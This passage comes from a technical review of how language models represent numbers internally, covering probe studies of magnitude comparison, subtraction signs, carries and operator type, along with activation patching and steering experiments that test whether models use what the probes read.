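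Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, study one 28-layer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in more detail. Their prompts ended with a phrase such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is", and the model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. They fitted ridge probes at every layer and token to predict the logarithm of each number and which number was larger.

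At layer 13, the hidden state at the second number held that number's magnitude along one direction. In layer 14, an attention head copied the first number's magnitude into the same hidden state along another, nearly perpendicular direction. The state was then close to a sum of two parts:

h = v₁ f₁(a) + v₂ f₂(b)

Here f₁ and f₂ are roughly logarithmic. On the plane spanned by v₁ and v₂, a straight line separates the pairs with a > b from those with a < b. This matches the theoretical prediction for order. The MLPs of layers 14 and 15 combine the two values only afterwards, into a single direction that holds the result, which the model then uses, according to the team's interventions.

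An order probe can therefore succeed before the model has compared the numbers. In this experiment, a probe could read the order about one layer before the model computed it, both at roughly half the model's depth. The test was easy, however, because the two numbers always had different first digits.

The choice of token can shift the curve by more than that. In a version with three numbers, Hindupur and colleagues found flags at layer 15 on the second and third numbers, each marking whether that number was the largest so far. At the last token, they found the position of the largest number at layer 20. An order probe fitted only at the end of the prompt could give a later onset than one fitted at the last number in the same model.

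### When the two numbers are close

Comparing two predicted magnitudes works badly for close numbers, even when the magnitude probes have a high R². The mixed-notation probe for Mistral-7B had an R² above 0.998, but over numbers with 2 to 9 digits, an R² of 0.998 allows errors with a standard deviation of about 0.34 doublings, or 27%.

If the errors on the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, the difference between the predictions has a standard deviation of 0.48 doublings. When one number is twice the other, the predictions are in the correct order 98% of the time. For 570 and 580, which are 0.025 doublings apart, they are in the correct order 52% of the time. This roughly matches the results of Yuchi and colleagues, who saw accuracy start to fall once the numbers differed by less than a factor of two. The median error for Mistral-7B was only 2.3%, so a minority of large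 errors probably accounts for much of the spread.

The order probe has the advantage of reading the end of the question, where the model may already have combined the numbers, and of being trained directly on their order. A magnitude regression minimizes squared error over the whole range, so putting 570 and 580 in the right order barely reduces its error. A logistic probe has little loss on pairs that are far apart, so close pairs have more influence on its weights.

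To separate these advantages, Yuchi and colleagues fitted a third probe, a regression that predicts log₂(a/b) from the end of the question. It beat the comparison of two predicted magnitudes in every model and at every ratio, which suggests the token position helps. It did about as well as the order probe in three models, but in the other four the order probe was much better on close pairs. The team presumes these four models carry out the comparison internally.

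That is plausible but not certain, because part of the difference could come from the choice of loss. The regression on log₂(a/b) has to fit large ratios accurately, while the order probe only has to place a boundary at a = b. Applying the Qwen analysis of separate magnitudes and a later result direction to all seven models would give a clearer answer.

### Why the answers are worse than the probes

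Yuchi and colleagues conclude that models "know more about numbers than they can say". Some of the causes of this gap have little to do with knowledge of numbers.

The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on 8,000 labelled pairs, while the model was given only one worked example. Fine-tuning the models on the same 8,000 pairs raised their average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%. The average gap to the probes, which were fitted to the models before fine-tuning, shrank from 39 points to 5. Most of the original gap may therefore be due to the models' lack of training on the task.

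Position bias also affects accuracy. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always answered with the second number, whatever its size. Swapping the two numbers in the worked example changed Llama-2-7B's choice, and it always picked the position that had held the right answer in the example. An accuracy of 50% therefore doesn't measure how well the model represents magnitude. Giving five examples with the right answer in alternating positions removed this bias in Llama-2, Mistral and OLMo-2, and every model improved. But on pairs within about 7% of each other, the small models still did no better than guessing, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini got 75% to 85% right.

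Cacioli found a similar problem in a later Mistral model. When asked to choose between two ordinary numbers labelled A and B, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 scored 50.0% because it always chose by position, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 99.9%. He rules out formatting as the cause and suggests that Mistral lacks a working way to read out comparisons. But in his own intervention experiments, both models were right on at least 97% of comparisons between ordinary numbers, so the prompt seems the more likely cause.

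The gap also appears when the model has to recall the numbers. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked models questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" From the hidden state at each person's name, a PLS regression with five components predicted the birth year with an R² above 0.8 in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. If the years were normally distributed, ordering pairs of people by predictions with an R² of 0.8 would be right about 85% of the time. With the best of ten prompts, the models' yes-or-no answers were right 76%, 67% and 58% of the time, respectively.

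These figures are not directly comparable, because the team fitted the regressions only on questions the model had answered correctly. The prompt affected scores more than the choice of model did. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 4% and 58% depending on the wording, and a score of 4% on a yes-or-no question probably means the model did not answer in the expected form.

Yuchi and colleagues offer another explanation, that accurate representations appear too late in the network for the model to use them. As evidence, they report that the average performance of probes on the first three layers, though still low, correlates strongly with the accuracy of the models' answers. The probe accuracies in their main table correlate less strongly with answer accuracy, at about 0.45.

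This evidence is weak because it comes from only seven models, three built on Llama and two on Qwen, and two of the seven were answering by position. A correlation across so few related models could come from any difference in their training.

### Adding the probe's loss to training

Yuchi and colleagues tested whether better internal representations lead to better answers. They fine-tuned each model with a combined loss:

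total loss = loss on the written answer + β × loss of the order probe

The probe was trained together with the model and placed at 90% of the model's depth, with β set to 0.02 (a different β from the one that describes spacing). The training signal from the probe passes back into earlier layers, so it can change how the model represents the numbers there. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices.

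With the probe loss, average accuracy rose from 91.6% to 94.8%, which removes 38% of the errors that remained after ordinary fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved by 11 points and Mistral-7B by nearly 4, while Llama-2-7B got only two more of the 1,600 test problems right. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got ten more wrong, a drop of 0.6 points that is within the margin of error. The paper doesn't report the spread across training runs, so differences of 2 or 3 points may also be partly due to chance.

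The team interprets the result as evidence that better knowledge causes better answers. But the probe's label is also the answer to the question, so the extra loss trains the model on the same task a second time and could improve the answers without improving the representation of magnitude. A better test would add a loss that sharpens the representation of the numbers without revealing the answer. The closest the team came was a loss for predicting each number's magnitude, which did not help, perhaps because magnitude was already easy to read on this dataset.

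The paper acknowledges other limits. The experiments do not change the hidden states while a model is answering, so they don't show how the model uses them. All the probed models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, the questions follow one template, and no exponent is negative. On numbers from scientific papers, the best magnitude probe for Mistral-7B had an R² of only 0.51 and a median error of 19%. The probes also ignore units, which can change which quantity is larger, as with 5 miles and 50 metres.

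### The missing minus sign

Jobanputra and colleagues found a similar gap in subtraction. They tested eight pretrained models on problems a − b, using numbers that each model's tokenizer keeps as single tokens (0 to 9 for Gemma-2 and Qwen3, 0 to 999 for Llama-3 and OLMo-2). Nearly all the models did well when a was larger than b and badly when a was smaller. The table shows accuracy in per cent on problems with a negative result.

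| Model | No examples | No examples, ignoring the sign | Five examples | Five examples, ignoring the sign | Instruction-tuned version, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 25 | 0 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3 | 34 | 0 | 92 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 34 | 31 | 88 | 91 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 | 49 | 2 | 91 | 100 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 4 | 96 | 19 | 99 | 100 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 14 | 97 | 5 | 95 | 88 |
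| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 37 | 5 | 96 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64 | 72 | 55 | 91 | 100 |

The OLMo models show the effect most clearly, nearly always producing the right digits without the minus sign. Without examples, five of the eight models got even the digits right less than half the time. Five worked examples corrected the digits in every model but rarely the sign. The same gap between digits and sign appeared when the team rewrote the problems as −b + a, so it isn't specific to a − b.

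The final-layer sign probes were close to perfect on single-token numbers and almost as accurate on longer ones, at 99.6% for Gemma-2 9B, 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99.9% for Qwen3-8B. The team concludes that the models represent the sign internally but fail to write it.

This mismatch is striking at the final layer, because the model also chooses its next token using weighted sums of that layer's hidden state. The paper does not specify which token the probe used. If it was the last token of the prompt, then one weighted sum of that state separates negative from positive results almost perfectly, while the weighted sums that score the output tokens usually rank a digit above the minus sign.

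The probe may still be detecting something simpler than "the answer is negative". With single-digit numbers, a linear probe on one-hot digits can score 100% without a network, by giving each digit a weight equal to its value and subtracting. The Llama result avoids this problem only in part. A probe that guessed when two numbers from 0 to 999 differed by 3 or less, and was right otherwise, would score 99.7%, so reaching the reported 99.7% for single-token numbers requires distinguishing numbers that are quite close together.

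The Llama probe may also have memorised some problems, because the data consist of 2,000 problems in five wordings and the paper does not describe the split.

Instruction-tuned versions of the models answered 88% to 100% of the negative problems correctly. The team did not probe these versions, so we cannot tell whether the tuning changed the hidden states or only the way the model turns them into text.

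### Do the curves for order and sign agree?

The sign of a − b is the same label as the order of a and b, so probes for the two should show the same accuracy curve across layers if the model handles both questions alike. None of these studies measured the curve for sign. Jobanputra and colleagues probed only the final layer, and Zhu and colleagues probed subtraction at every layer but used only positive results. Final-layer accuracies for sign and order are similarly high, but this is weak evidence of agreement because the experiments differ in almost every respect.

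| | Yuchi and colleagues | Hindupur and colleagues | Jobanputra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Order | Order | Sign of a − b |
| Question | Which is larger? | What is the maximum? | What is the difference? |
| Numbers | 2 to 9 digits, mixed notation | Two digits | 0 to 9 or 0 to 999, plus longer numbers |
| Token | End of the question | Every token | Not specified |
| Layers | All | All | Final only |
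| Models | Seven, 7B to 8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B |

The mixed-notation study and the subtraction study both include Qwen3-8B, possibly in different versions. Its order probe scored 98.9% across two notations, while its sign probe scored 100% on only 90 different subtractions. Both studies also include Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned in one and pretrained in the other.

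The best available guess for the sign curve comes from when the model combines the two numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, order became readable at the second number about halfway through the network, and Mamidanna and colleagues found similar timing for addition in Llama-3-8B. If subtraction works the same way, a sign probe's accuracy should rise steeply around the middle layers.

Using the logit lens, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) found in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* that the lead of the sign a model is about to write peaks in the last quarter of the network in most cases, including on plain subtraction. This is compatible with a sign probe's accuracy rising earlier, since answers usually appear later in the lens than in a probe.

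A direct test would give one model the same pairs of numbers in two prompts, "52 - 71 =" and "Which is larger, 52 or 71?" Researchers could fit a probe at every layer for each prompt, keep the test numbers out of training, and plot the accuracy of both sets of probes by layer. Applying each probe to the other prompt would show whether the model uses the same direction for both questions.

The −b + a problems allow a sharper test of what a sign probe detects. "52 - 71" and "-71 + 52" have the same negative result, but the number with the smaller absolute value comes first only in "52 - 71". A probe trained on a − b that detects the sign of the result should also work on −b + a, while one that has only learned whether the first number is smaller in absolute value would get nearly every problem wrong.

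## Operator type and the stages of a calculation in pretrained language models

A probe can easily identify the operator in "52 - 71 =" because the minus sign is a token with its own embedding. Reasoning steps, word problems and expressions with several operators are harder tests. Some studies that use them also track the numbers, carries and results through the same network, so their findings suggest an order in which the parts of a calculation become readable.

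### Operator type in reasoning steps

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, probed three models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with step-by-step solutions. They labelled the hidden state at the end of each step, such as "She makes 9 × 2 = 18 dollars", as addition, subtraction or multiplication. They then fitted L2-penalised logistic regressions (C = 1) to 80% of the steps and tested them on the rest.

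| Model | Operator-type accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 71.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct | 81.8% |

These accuracies are low, given that the operator usually appears in the step itself, a few tokens before the probed position. Some steps contain two different operators but get only one label, which may explain part of the shortfall. Ye and colleagues also give no majority baseline. Random guessing among three classes is right 33% of the time, but if half the steps were multiplications, always answering "multiplication" would score 50%.

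The test set was probably very small, since the three accuracies match 47, 49 and 54 correct answers out of 66, and no smaller shared test set produces all three. With 66 steps, each accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, and the gap between Llama and DeepSeek is only seven steps. The team reports one accuracy per model without saying which layer it comes from, so the results don't show at which layer operator type becomes readable.

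### Operator type in word problems

In a word problem, the model has to infer the operation. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, probed the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on GSM-Symbolic, a dataset that turns GSM8K problems into templates with varying names and numbers. They told the model to answer without showing its reasoning and read the hidden state just before the answer. The model solves 24% of the problems this way, compared with 95% with written reasoning. The probes used 1,200 problems that it solved, so they mostly cover easier ones.

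At every layer, yes/no probes tested for words from the story ("Janet", "ducks"), the operators needed, the numbers used in the calculation, and the final answer. Random guessing would score 0.50. No template appeared in both training and test data. Qu and Gomes then repeated the experiment on 861 solved problems from SVAMP, a benchmark whose designers tried to prevent shortcuts based on wording.

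| Probe target | GSM-Symbolic | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Story words | falls from 0.78 to 0.53 at layer 22 | falls from 0.71 to 0.51 at layer 22 |
| Operators | rises by layer 22, then stays high | 0.90 at layer 22, 0.98 from layer 36 |
| Numbers in the calculation | near chance, then 0.77 at layer 40 | 0.71 at layer 40 |
| Final answer | near chance at layer 40, 0.93 at layer 80 | 0.58 at layer 40, 0.95 at layer 80 |

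So a probe could decode the operators about a quarter of the way through the network, well before the numbers reached the last token. However, words such as "left" and "each" hint at the operation and occur in many templates, so a probe can use them even when the training and test templates differ. SVAMP makes this shortcut less useful, so its result is the stronger of the two.

The operators alone also do not determine the calculation, since 16 × 3 − 4 and 16 − 3 × 4 use the same two. Qu and Gomes did not probe for the full sequence of operations, because one problem has many equivalent formulas and therefore no single correct label. Based on activation patching, they place the planning of this sequence at layer 36.

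They also located the stages without labels, by measuring the angles between hidden states. At layers 22 and 36, states from different templates became less alike, while states from the same template stayed equally similar. At layer 40, states from the same template also became less alike, as one would expect if information about their different numbers had just entered those states. The last change came at layer 80, the final layer, and the study's two smaller models also changed at their final layers. An extra normalisation step in the saved states, like the one Jiang found for Pythia, could produce these final-layer changes.

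The fall in accuracy for story words applies only to the token before the answer. The names are still encoded at their own tokens, and the model can retrieve them through attention. When Qu and Gomes asked the model to write out its reasoning and probed the start of the reply, accuracy on story words fell only to 0.68 at layer 22 and rose again at layer 40, presumably because the model was about to use the names.

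### Operator precedence

Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, asked whether a probe can identify which of two operations comes first. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct expressions with three numbers from 1 to 9, such as "2+3*3=". Each contained one addition or subtraction and one multiplication or division, with brackets in different places or none. They kept only the 4,401 of 8,547 prompts that the model answered correctly.

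A logistic regression fitted to the hidden state at each operator's token, before and after the first layer's attention, predicted whether that operation comes first or second. The reported accuracy on held-out examples is 100%, with no baseline given.

A probe at the operator's own token could not reach 100% accuracy on these expressions. The prompts "2*(3+4)=" and "2*3+4=" both begin with "2*", so the hidden state at the multiplication sign is the same in both, yet the multiplication comes second in one and first in the other. If all six arrangements in the dataset were equally common, the best possible probe would classify 11 of every 12 operators correctly, or about 92%.

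The probe's data may therefore have left out some arrangements. In the team's examples, "(2+3)*4=" and "(2*3)+4=", the operator inside the brackets comes first, so a closing bracket just before an operator reveals that operator's label. Alternatively, the tokenizer may have merged the multiplication sign with the opening bracket after it, which would also reveal the label. In either case the probe could succeed by detecting a bracket, so its 100% accuracy in the first layer is weak evidence that the model represents precedence.

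The team also looked for intermediate results, such as the 9 in "2+3*3=". A linear probe predicted their values with a high R² in the layers after the first. However, a weighted sum of two numbers drawn evenly from 1 to 9 explains 88% of the variation in their product, so the probe would score well even if the state held only the two numbers.

The logit lens, a stricter measure, ranked the intermediate result first in 64% of prompts, between layers 16 and 27 of 28 (counting from 0). The result always reached first place after an MLP, not after an attention sublayer. In the other 36% of prompts it never ranked first, which is weak evidence that the model skipped the step, since the model does not have to write the intermediate result.

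### From expression type to answer in Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Yan's study of addition covers the most stages in a single model. All its probes read the last token of prompts such as "Calculate: 45+23 = ", and Yan reports their accuracy at each of the 32 layers.

The earliest signal he finds is what he calls formula structure. The probe distinguishes a + b, b + a and a + a, where a is always the larger number. It is in effect an order probe, because it predicts whether the first number is larger than, smaller than or equal to the second. Trained on two-digit numbers, it was most accurate around layer 10. On four-digit numbers, which were not in its training data, it reached nearly 100% around layer 14.

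The two-digit result is probably inflated. Yan drew 5,000 random examples of a + b, but only 4,005 pairs of two-digit numbers exist. With a random 80/20 split, about 63% of the test problems would also have been in the training set. The four-digit result does not have this problem. Llama 3 splits a four-digit number into a three-digit token and a single digit, and comparing the three-digit tokens is enough to tell which number is larger in nearly all random pairs. The probe's success on four-digit numbers suggests that the model marks the larger number in a similar way for one-token and two-token numbers.

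Mamidanna and colleagues found that the last token of Llama-3-8B does not need information specific to the other numbers until about layer 15, but in Yan's curves the order of the numbers can be read from that token by layer 10. If the same is true of subtraction, a sign probe could succeed about a third of the way through the network, earlier than the middle layers that evidence from other models suggests.

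Yan next used probes to predict whether the units, tens and hundreds columns each produced a carry, with a balanced set of 1,000 three-digit additions for each column. Accuracy began to climb around layer 14 and was close to 100% in all three columns by layer 19. The accuracy of the probe for the exact sum also levelled off at layer 19, for each of five ranges of sums between 500 and 909.

A linear probe can compute a carry from the digits before the model has done so, which makes the carry easier to decode than its place in the sequence suggests. The order probe succeeded earlier, but it had roughly ten times as many training examples, which may explain part of the difference.

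Yan's third stage consists of the individual digits of the sum. Ten-way probes for the hundreds, tens and units digits improved from the middle layers until about layer 28, then levelled off. This late plateau is odd, because a probe that can tell 503 from 504 at layer 19 has already identified the last digit. Yan takes the delay as a sign that the model turns the result into a more abstract numerical form in its deeper layers.

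The delay could also come from the probes. The sum probe chose among ten neighbouring sums and had about 320 training examples for each. The units-digit probe had to group 103, 113, 123 and so on into one class, with about 800 training problems in total for all ten digits. A hidden state can separate individual sums without making it easy to group them by units digit. Refitting the digit probes on several thousand problems would show whether the nine-layer delay persists.

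The answer appeared last in the logit lens. Across 1,000 problems, the correct sum first became the top-ranked token between layers 23 and 31. Yan's first version, from June 2025, is inconsistent about the peak, which is at layer 30 in the results, with 45.4% of the problems, but at layer 28 in the analysis. Layer 30 is more plausible because it comes with a percentage. Yan's November 2025 version keeps the same order of stages.

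His figures for how well the digit probe transfers are also inconsistent. He trained a probe for the hundreds digit on addition and applied it to the results of subtraction and multiplication. In one place, he reports that accuracy peaks above 80% on multiplication and at 60% to 70% on subtraction. In another, he reports that it approaches 90% on both and is higher on subtraction. The operations seem to partly share a representation of the digit, but we can't tell from these figures which of the two is closer to addition.

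Several curves fall slightly after their peak. Accuracy on expression type declines after layer 10 for two-digit numbers and after layer 14 for four-digit ones, and the carry probes dip after layers 18 to 20. Yan suggests that later updates partly obscure information that the model no longer needs. The small carry datasets make this effect more likely.

Yan compares the probes only with chance (50% for carries and 10% for digits), not with a random-network or input-only baseline. The evidence for the early order signal is therefore weaker than the evidence for the jumps in the middle layers. The sum probes stayed near chance for the first eight layers, which is hard to explain if they were exploiting a flaw in the dataset.

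### One digit at a time in Qwen3-4B

Qwen models write one digit per token, so each digit of the answer has its own hidden state. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to study the 36-layer Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

They compared linear probes with the logit lens at every layer, for both the correct digit and the digit the model went on to write:

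| Layers | Linear probe | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 23 | near chance | near chance |
| 24 to 29 | above 90% | low |
| 30 to 36 | high | rises to match the probe |

Up to layer 23, the hidden states clustered by the digit the model had just written, which is the token at that position. The clusters broke up at layer 24, where the accuracy of separate MLP probes for the sum of the digits in the current column also jumped. Accuracy on the carry from the columns to the right was more erratic in the middle layers, then peaked along with that of the other probes. When the team probed the attention and MLP updates separately, carry accuracy rose in sharper steps in the attention updates, so attention probably brings the carry to this token.

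Wen and colleagues conclude from the gap between the probe and the lens at layers 24 to 29 that the model first computes the digit in a form unrelated to its output vocabulary. The gap is real, but the two methods may not be comparable. The probe's output is always one of ten digits. If the lens was scored over the whole vocabulary, the right digit could outscore the other nine and still rank below an unrelated token. Restricting the lens to the ten digit tokens would show whether this explains the gap.

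The carry suits a linear probe because it is a weighted sum of the digits, rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so together they contribute 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51 to the hundreds column. Rounding this down gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 6. Wen and colleagues call the unrounded value the carry potential.

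Qwen3-4B's mistakes cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number. The team fitted an error model in which Qwen3-4B estimates the carry potential with normally distributed noise and then rounds down. The best fit had a noise standard deviation of about 0.05 and explained 80% of the variation in error rates. With that much noise, Qwen3-4B would get the carry wrong about 16% of the time at a carry potential of 0.95 and almost never at 0.5.

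They also fitted logistic regressions to the final layer, at the fifth digit of the answer:

| Target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model writes | 98.8% |
| Last digit of the column sum | 98.6% |
| Carry into the column | 96.8% |
| Correct digit | 94.9% |
| Whether the model's digit is correct | 82.4% |

The first row roughly shows the fitting error. The model picks its digit by applying a linear classifier to this same state after normalisation, so a perfectly fitted probe should score close to 100%. Differences of one or two points between the other rows therefore mean little. Fitting error is a less likely explanation for the gap of about four points between the digit the model writes and the correct digit. This gap makes sense because the final state is mainly used to produce the model's own output.

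### When the model is about to reason in writing

Dalton's study of Olmo-3 7B seems to contradict these results. At the final prompt token, probes for carries beat their baselines at every layer, but probes for the answer's digits never clearly did. The table gives averages over the 32 layers for two versions of the model, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after the later reinforcement learning.

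| Target | Most common class | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry into a column | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Carry out of a column | 54.8% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| Digit of the answer | 25.2% | 22.8% | 22.7% |

Yan's carry curves start low and end near 100%. Dalton's are flat, with no layer above 78%, so his probes may be detecting the rough size of the digits rather than a carry that the model has computed. Two-thirds of the way through the written reasoning, this signal had nearly disappeared, with accuracies between 57% and 61%.

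The digits are most likely missing because Dalton's prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, while Yan's ended just before the sum. Qu and Gomes found the same contrast within one model. When Llama-3.3-70B was about to write out its reasoning, probes for the numbers and the final answer stayed close to chance in all 80 layers.

The Olmo models could add. On a separate set of 100 two- and four-digit additions, the two versions answered 99% and 98% correctly without any written reasoning. Since they can evidently produce the answer when it comes next, a failed probe at the end of a prompt may only show that the model does not need the result for the next token. The small training sets could also explain the failure. Probing the same models on prompts that require only the answer would distinguish between these explanations.

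### The sequences by relative depth

The table expresses each study's layers as relative depths. For Qu and Gomes, the first column gives the layer where story words fade. In Llama-3.3-70B, the operators also become readable at that layer.

| Model | Study | Type of problem | Numbers arrive | Result, linear probe | Result, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Yan | 0.31 | not measured | 0.50 to 0.59 | 0.72 to 0.97 |
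| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Qu and Gomes | 0.28 | 0.50 | rises from 0.50 to 1.00 | not measured |
| Gemma-2-9B | Qu and Gomes | 0.26 | 0.76 | rises from 0.76 to 1.00 | not measured |
| Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct | Qu and Gomes | 0.48 | 0.77 | rises from 0.77 to 1.00 | not measured |
| Qwen3-4B | Wen and colleagues | not measured | not measured | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues | not measured | not measured | not comparable | 0.57 to 0.96 (intermediate result) |

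The studies agree most on the order of the stages. Wherever researchers measured both, the type of problem was readable in earlier layers than the result, and the result was readable with a linear probe before it was readable with the logit lens. The gap between the two methods was at least four layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and about six in Qwen3-4B.

The depth of this transfer varies more between models. In Llama-3.3-70B, the numbers reach the last token halfway through the network, which matches the layers where Mamidanna and colleagues found the transfer in Llama-3-8B. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B, they arrive about three-quarters of the way through. Llama models may do this earlier, but three models are too few to establish a difference between families. Hindupur and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct brings two numbers together about halfway through when it picks the larger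 one.

The result also takes longer to emerge in word problems, building up over the whole second half of Llama-3.3-70B, whereas in single additions it appears within a few layers. Word problems often need several operations in a row, and the curve averages over problems with different numbers of steps, so sudden jumps at different layers would look like a gradual rise.

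## Interventions: whether the model uses what the probe reads

A linear probe has its own weights, which the language model never applies. A sign probe can therefore score 100% at some layer even if no later layer uses the weighted sum it reads. The probe may also be detecting something that accompanies the property, as when a probe for reasoning type detects the format of the questions. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers change a hidden state while the model is running and check whether the answer changes. Fine-tuning with an added probe loss does not show whether the original model uses the information, because it changes the model.

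### Activation patching and steering

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, describe the usual version, which takes three runs. For the sign of a subtraction, they could look like this:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "52 - 71 =" and we save its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads "52 - 31 =", which has a positive result.
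3. In the patched run, it reads "52 - 31 =" again, but we replace one hidden state, such as the one at the last token after layer 16, with the saved one.

Activation patching copies a hidden state from a run with a negative answer into a run with a positive one. If the model then gives a negative answer, the copied state carries enough information to determine the sign. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where patches work. A patch at the last token after the final layer always transfers the next token, because the model computes that token from this state alone.

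Replacing the whole state does not show that the model uses the direction a probe found. A narrower patch swaps only the part of the state along one direction v, scaled to length 1:

h′ = h + (v · (h_clean − h)) v

Steering needs no second prompt. It moves the hidden state along a direction by a chosen amount α:

h′ = h + αv

For a sign probe, v would be the probe's weights, again scaled to length 1. A positive α then moves the state towards "negative".

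Either test can show that an intervention is enough to change the answer, but the model may still be able to compute the same answer another way. A large steering vector can also change the answer just by disturbing the hidden state, so a steering experiment needs a control that adds a random vector of the same length.

A negative result is harder to interpret. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), the researchers first tested their steering method by pushing the model towards a different answer at the point where it gives its answer. The answer changed in none of 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion from the steering experiment. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, reports that steering along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength, while activation patching on the same task had an effect at particular layers. With steering alone, the researchers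 might have concluded that the model did not use the information.

A model can also use information that probes can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the object tokens influenced the model's answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the same tokens, but changing them no longer affected the answer.

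### Information that arrives too late

Bertolazzi and colleagues found a case where models compute the right number but don't use it. They asked four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, whether short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples" were valid. All four could compute the sum, but they often accepted solutions that repeated a wrong number. Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only 12% of these solutions correctly.

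Attention heads in the lower and middle layers compared the two written numbers. A linear probe could read the correct sum only in higher layers, after this comparison. The team then added Qwen's hidden state after layer 22 at the first digit of the written result to its hidden state in layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy rose by about 81 points.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation across seven models that accurate representations can appear too late for a model to use. It shows that the later state is useful when the model has it early, but not that timing is the only cause of the errors. The test also covered only sums of two single-digit numbers.

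### Where models write the wrong sign

Agarwal and colleagues applied both tests to the sign a model writes in the middle of a calculation. They collected 3,253 solutions from five open-weight models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. The problems were determinants of 4×4 matrices and integrals that need integration by parts, which both require tracking many signs. In 1,528 of the solutions, the model wrote one wrong sign but got the sizes of the numbers right. The other 1,725 were correct. In one determinant, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus instead of a plus and got 323 instead of 83.

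The team replayed each solution and applied the logit lens at the token just before the sign. They tracked the sign lead (the score of the sign the model wrote minus the score of the other sign) and recorded the layer where it was largest. This peak fell in the last quarter of the network in 72% to 97% of determinant errors and 70% to 100% of integral errors, depending on the model. The team excluded cases with a final lead below 2 from these figures. The lead also peaked late in correct solutions, except for Gemma-3-27B's determinants, where it did so in only 36%.

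Some of the early peaks did not come from the calculation. In Qwen, every early peak on determinants came at the embedding, before any layer had run. The token before the sign was usually a pair of closing brackets, and its embedding alone favours a minus by almost 5 points on the lens's scale. A sign probe could also beat chance by recognising the preceding token.

The late peaks do not show that the models compute the sign late, since the team did not train any probes, and a trained probe might have read the sign earlier than the lens did.

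They then tested whether changing the late layers would change the sign. As their direction d, they took the output layer's weights for the minus token minus its weights for the plus token, with an adjustment for normalisation. In each model they picked two late layers whose MLPs pushed strongly towards the written sign, and changed each MLP's output o to

o′ = o − α(d · o)d

Setting α = 1 removes the component of the output along d. The main results use α = 3, which reverses that component and doubles its size.

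| Model | Determinant errors with a late peak | Minus signs flipped in wrong determinants | Minus signs flipped in wrong integrals | Minus signs flipped in correct determinants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 33 of 84 | 33 of 61 | 74 of 126 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 62 of 185 | 69 of 91 | 92 of 147 |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 6 of 173 | 4 of 108 | 2 of 176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 42 of 121 | 21 of 26 | 131 of 138 |
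| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 11 of 39 | 13 of 35 | 66 of 159 |

A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of the 923 minus signs in wrong solutions, so the effect is specific to d. But d does not distinguish wrong signs from right ones. In Llama, it flipped 95% of the correct minus signs in determinants and none of the 72 correct plus signs. In Mistral, it also flipped 42 of 53 correct plus signs, so its effect there was not specific to minus signs. A flip means that the other sign became more likely than the original at that one token. The models did not finish the altered solutions in these tests, so we don't know how many final answers would have improved.

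### Why localisation does not imply steerability

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, localisation means finding the layers that write the sign, and steerability means that a change at those layers changes the sign. Localisation looked good in all ten combinations of model and task. But on problems not used to choose the layers or direction, the share of flipped signs ranged from 4% to 93%. The title refers mainly to Phi-4, which had the largest share of late peaks and by far the fewest flips.

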